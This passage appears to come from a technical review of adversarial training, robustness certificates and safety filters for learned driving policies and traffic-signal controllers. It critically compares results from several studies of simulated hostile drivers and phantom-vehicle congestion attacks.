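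Niu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving*, use a game in which the driving policy leads and the attacking cars follow. The policy updates itself on the assumption that these cars will respond as harmfully as they can. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) had already proposed such a game as an alternative to Pinto and colleagues' method, which gives the two sides equal roles.

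For each possible change to the driving policy, the Stackelberg update adds two effects:

total effect = direct effect + effect of the attackers' changed response

For example, leaving a longer gap might help against attackers who brake suddenly, but it gives them room to cut in. An ordinary update counts only the benefit against sudden braking. The method also penalises attacks that are too hard for the current driver and, in the main experiment, updates the driver five times as often as the attackers.

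Niu and colleagues simulated a three-lane highway with one driver and five attacking cars, whose starting positions came from recorded German traffic. The driver first trained in ordinary simulated traffic. The table compares several training methods, with results averaged over three runs. The middle column shows how often each driver crashed with the attackers from its own training.

| Training method | Crashes in ordinary traffic | Crashes with own attackers | Attackers crash into each other |
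|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 12.4% | – | – |
| Equal roles, as in Pinto and colleagues | 57.0% | 6.5% | 93.6% |
| Simple turn-taking | 61.5% | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| Stackelberg | 15.7% | 13.4% | 68.6% |

The Stackelberg driver has the worst figure of the three in the middle column because the other methods produced attackers that nearly always hit each other, which ended the run before they could reach the driver. The drivers trained against these attackers learned little and crashed in more than half of the runs in ordinary traffic.

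The Stackelberg attackers were more effective. The driver collided with them in 33.2 percent of runs before adversarial training and 13.4 percent after it. Part of this fall could come from runs that ended early, because the attackers hit each other more often in the test after training. Crashes per 100 metres driven, a measure that largely avoids this problem, fell by 58 percent, so most of the improvement seems real. The count of collisions between attackers is doubtful, though, because Niu and colleagues report such collisions in 54 percent of runs with only one attacking car.

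The training raised the driver's crash rate in ordinary traffic from 12.4 to 15.7 percent with five cars, and tripled it from 3.4 to 10.3 percent with one other car. Niu and colleagues attribute the five-car result to the trained driver being more conservative, but caution alone would not normally cause more crashes. On a public road, where attacks are rare, the extra crashes could easily kill more people than the training saves.

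### Attackers that the policy has not met

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, tested driving policies against attacks from other training programmes. Their own generator, SAGE, starts with a network that predicts vehicles' paths. They fine-tune one copy to cause collisions and another to drive realistically, and then blend the parameters θ of the two:

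θ = (1 − λ) × θ(realistic) + λ × θ(hostile)

Training starts with a small λ and gradually raises both λ and the share of hostile scenes. The comparison includes policies trained on attacks from CAT, an earlier generator; others trained on attacks from a hand-written rule; and others trained only on recorded traffic. All the policies drove in scenes from the Waymo dataset. The first three columns of results show crash rates, and the last two come from the test against SAGE's attacks.

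| Trained on | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks | Route completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45% | 46% | 62% | 8.8 |
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% | 69% | 9.0 |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% | 58% | 6.9 |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 35% | 29% | 50% | 6.0 |

Every policy had the lowest crash rate against the generator it trained with, a sign of overfitting. The training still helped against unfamiliar attacks. Even in the worst mismatch, a policy trained on CAT's attacks crashed in 39 percent of rule-based attacks, compared with 46 percent for the policy trained on recorded traffic. Differences of one or two points mean little, because the results varied by about two to five points.

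The policy trained on rule-based attacks drove about a third slower than the one trained on recorded traffic and completed less of its route, so part of its safety came from driving less. The SAGE policy did not slow down, and Nie and colleagues report that it performed best overall in replayed ordinary traffic. They credit the gradual increase in difficulty. The SAGE policy still crashed in about three in ten hostile scenes.

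Mei and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SAGE, favor training scenes that the policy is likely to fail. A second network predicts the policy's chance of success in each scene, and the scene's weight is one minus that chance. A scene with a 40 percent chance of success gets a weight of 0.6 and comes up six times as often as one with a 90 percent chance. An impossible scene would get the highest weight, so the method depends heavily on their earlier step of making the attacks avoidable. They report fewer collisions in both normal and hostile traffic, and up to 40.6 percent fewer training steps than a baseline.

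*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also alternates between creating hostile variants of Waymo scenes and updating the driving policy. An expert intervenes at critical moments, which gives the policy an example of how to escape.

### Recent results with camera-based planners

Two other studies from 2026 retrained planners that turn camera images into a driving path. These planners learn mainly by imitating recorded drivers, not by reinforcement learning, but training on hostile scenes can improve them in a similar way. Both studies used NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test in which the planner must avoid an impending collision.

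*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes scenes aimed at the weaknesses of a particular planner. Training on these scenes reduced the collision rate from 28.0 to 12.2 percent for the planner SparseDrive and from 37.5 to 19.2 percent for DiffusionDrive. SparseDrive's collision rate in ordinary recorded traffic did not change.

Hostile scenes not aimed at a particular planner reduced SparseDrive's rate to 19.1 percent but left DiffusionDrive's at 38.8 percent. In these scenes, the planner also had to imitate a recorded path that did not react to the attacker, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of aiming the attack from the effect of giving the planner a better example to follow.

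In *CriticalScenes* (2026), SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent after training, while the rate for UniAD, another planner, fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 percent. SparseDrive's collision rate after this training was as high as its rate before training in the other study, even though both studies used NeuroNCAP. Collision rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, and only the change within each study is informative.

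The *CriticalScenes* version of SparseDrive could also choose from 27 basic paths instead of 18. Adding the paths without the new training raised the collision rate to 57.0 percent, so the training must explain the improvement. The planner detected the dangerous vehicle 93.5 percent of the time before the training and 96.7 percent after it, so it seems to have learned mostly to respond better to vehicles it could already detect.

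### Signals under a congestion attack

The best-known claim for robust learned signals, a reduction in delay of up to 64.33 percent under a congestion attack, comes from Li, Niu and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Signal Planning for Resisting Congestion Attack in Green Transportation*. They simulated four intersections, each with its own learning agent. Each agent observes the number of vehicles queued for each phase and the average delay, and sets the length of each green. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each of the other agents, helps them cooperate. The agents lose reward for delay and for time vehicles spend in queues.

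The baseline was COP, the planning algorithm in I-SIG, running separately at each intersection. The attack was the "last vehicle" attack that Chen and colleagues had designed against COP, which uses one false vehicle at one intersection to prolong a green light. It raised average delay under COP at that intersection by 156.62 percent, while delay under the learned signals stayed about the same.

This was an easy test for the learned signals. The attack exploits COP's rule that a late vehicle must be served in the current plan, and the learned signals have no such rule. They count queued vehicles, so one false vehicle would raise a count by only about one. Larger numbers of false vehicles misled the Cologne controller, which also received queue lengths. Li, Niu and colleagues did not test an attack of that size or train an attacker against their own signals.

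COP was also a weak baseline, since the learned signals had 44.24 percent less delay even without an attack. If COP's normal delay is 100 units, theirs is about 56. An attack that raised COP's delay to 156 and left theirs unchanged would increase their advantage to 64 percent, although the learned signals had not improved. The paper does not show the calculation behind its figure, but this one is consistent with the results it describes.

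A fairer baseline would coordinate the four intersections and let COP plan more than two stages ahead. In the earlier I-SIG simulations, planning further ahead prevented most of the damage when every vehicle had a radio.

The experiment by Li, Niu and colleagues shows that a different design can avoid one of COP's known weaknesses. It doesn't test adversarial training, because the training they describe includes no attacks. The paper's environmental results also contain an error. The abstract reports a 2.40 percent fall in total carbon dioxide emissions, but the results table shows a rise of about 0.8 percent. The 2.40 percent matches the increase in the number of vehicles served.

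### What a robustness certificate proves

Adversarial training can only show that a policy withstood the attacks someone tried. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the policy's decision. One approach, which Schott and colleagues mention in their survey, builds a limit on sensitivity, called a Lipschitz bound, into the policy network.

Suppose the network gives each action a score and picks the highest. With a Lipschitz bound of K, changing every input by at most ε changes each score by at most Kε. An attacker could lower the best action's score by that much and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. The decision therefore cannot change if

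m > 2Kε

where m is the original lead of the best action. If a signal scores a green for N at 3 and one for E at 2, m is 1. If K is 0.1 per vehicle, the decision is safe against any change of fewer than five vehicles in each lane count. Ten phantom vehicles per lane would be outside the guarantee.

The proof applies equally to real vehicles, so the signal's decision will not change if four more people drive up to the stop line on E. A lower K makes the signal resist more phantoms but respond more slowly to traffic, and responding to traffic is the main reason for using adaptive control.

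Randomised smoothing, which the survey also lists, gives a similar guarantee. Engineers run the policy on many copies of the observation with random noise added, and use the action it chooses most often. The larger the majority, the more the input can change without changing that action. Because the majority is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

All of these bounds are useful only if the true situation has stayed the same, so that the original action is still right. That is no longer the case when a new vehicle appears in front of a car. In a list of nearby vehicles, the new entry may differ from an empty one by tens of metres, while the certificate might cover errors of half a metre. A wider certificate would not help, because it would prove that the policy acts as it would on an empty road when it should be braking.

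If a lane is blocked but all the observations are accurate, ε is zero and the certificate holds at every step, even while the queue grows. The proof covers only the policy's choice of action, not its consequences. Li, Liu and colleagues similarly separate bounded changes to images from hostile driving by other vehicles in their safety tests, and note that an attacker could not make such pixel-by-pixel changes to a real object.

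### Safety filters

A safety filter, or shield, checks each action before the controller carries it out and replaces any that would break a safety rule. Unlike a certificate for input noise, it can take the movement of other vehicles into account. For a car following another at the same speed, a simple rule requires a gap of at least

vt + v²/2a − v²/2b

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the braking of the car behind and b the braking of the car ahead. At 20 metres per second with a reaction time of half a second and equal braking, the minimum is 10 metres, as in the earlier example. If the filter allows only actions that keep the gap long enough at the next step, a car that starts at a safe distance will always be at a safe distance.

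The proof holds only when its assumptions are true. If the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the one behind at only 6, the minimum gap is 18.3 metres, and a filter set to 10 metres would allow a crash. The filter also cannot restore the gap once an attacker has cut in too close. It needs accurate positions too, because it could brake for no reason if it registers a car that isn't there.

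Schott and colleagues conclude that safety methods of this kind suit well-controlled environments, where engineers know the uncertainties, can measure them easily and can write suitable rules in advance. Traffic signals partly fit this description, while a public road with hostile drivers fits it much less well. A traffic signal's malfunction management unit is one such filter, and it needs no traffic data.

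Engineers can also train the policy with a penalty for breaking the safety rule. This may produce smoother driving than a filter that overrides the policy at the last moment, but it does not guarantee that the policy will always choose a safe action.

### What training cannot repair

When an attack changes the dynamics, training can teach the controller to perform as well as the new conditions allow, but it cannot restore the capacity of a blocked road or shorten the braking distance once another car has cut in.

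False data impose a different limit, because the controller may be unable to tell which situation it is in. Suppose no lane is blocked at the two-queue intersection, and the signal receives a report of 12 vehicles on N and 3 on E. If the report is true, green for N leaves 14 vehicles waiting after the next interval and green for E leaves 16. If ten of the vehicles on N are phantoms, green for N leaves 7 and green for E leaves 6. The right choice depends on whether the report is true, but the policy receives the same numbers in both cases.

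If only the next interval matters, the policy should serve N unless more than two thirds of such reports are false. Adversarial training can therefore only fit the policy's response to how often these reports were false in training. If false reports were rare, the policy will keep serving N in response to them, whereas if they were common, it will leave real drivers waiting on N.

A policy with memory can do better because it can compare successive reports. After a green for N, five vehicles should have left, but if only two were real, the reported queue may fall by too little. Schott and colleagues note that recurrent networks, which keep information from earlier steps, can reduce the effect of a single false observation and detect changes in the dynamics. But an adaptive attacker can remove three phantoms during the green, so that the reported queue falls by five, as a real queue of 12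 would. If the attacker keeps this up, the policy receives the same history as it would from a real queue, and only an independent source such as a pavement loop can reveal the difference.
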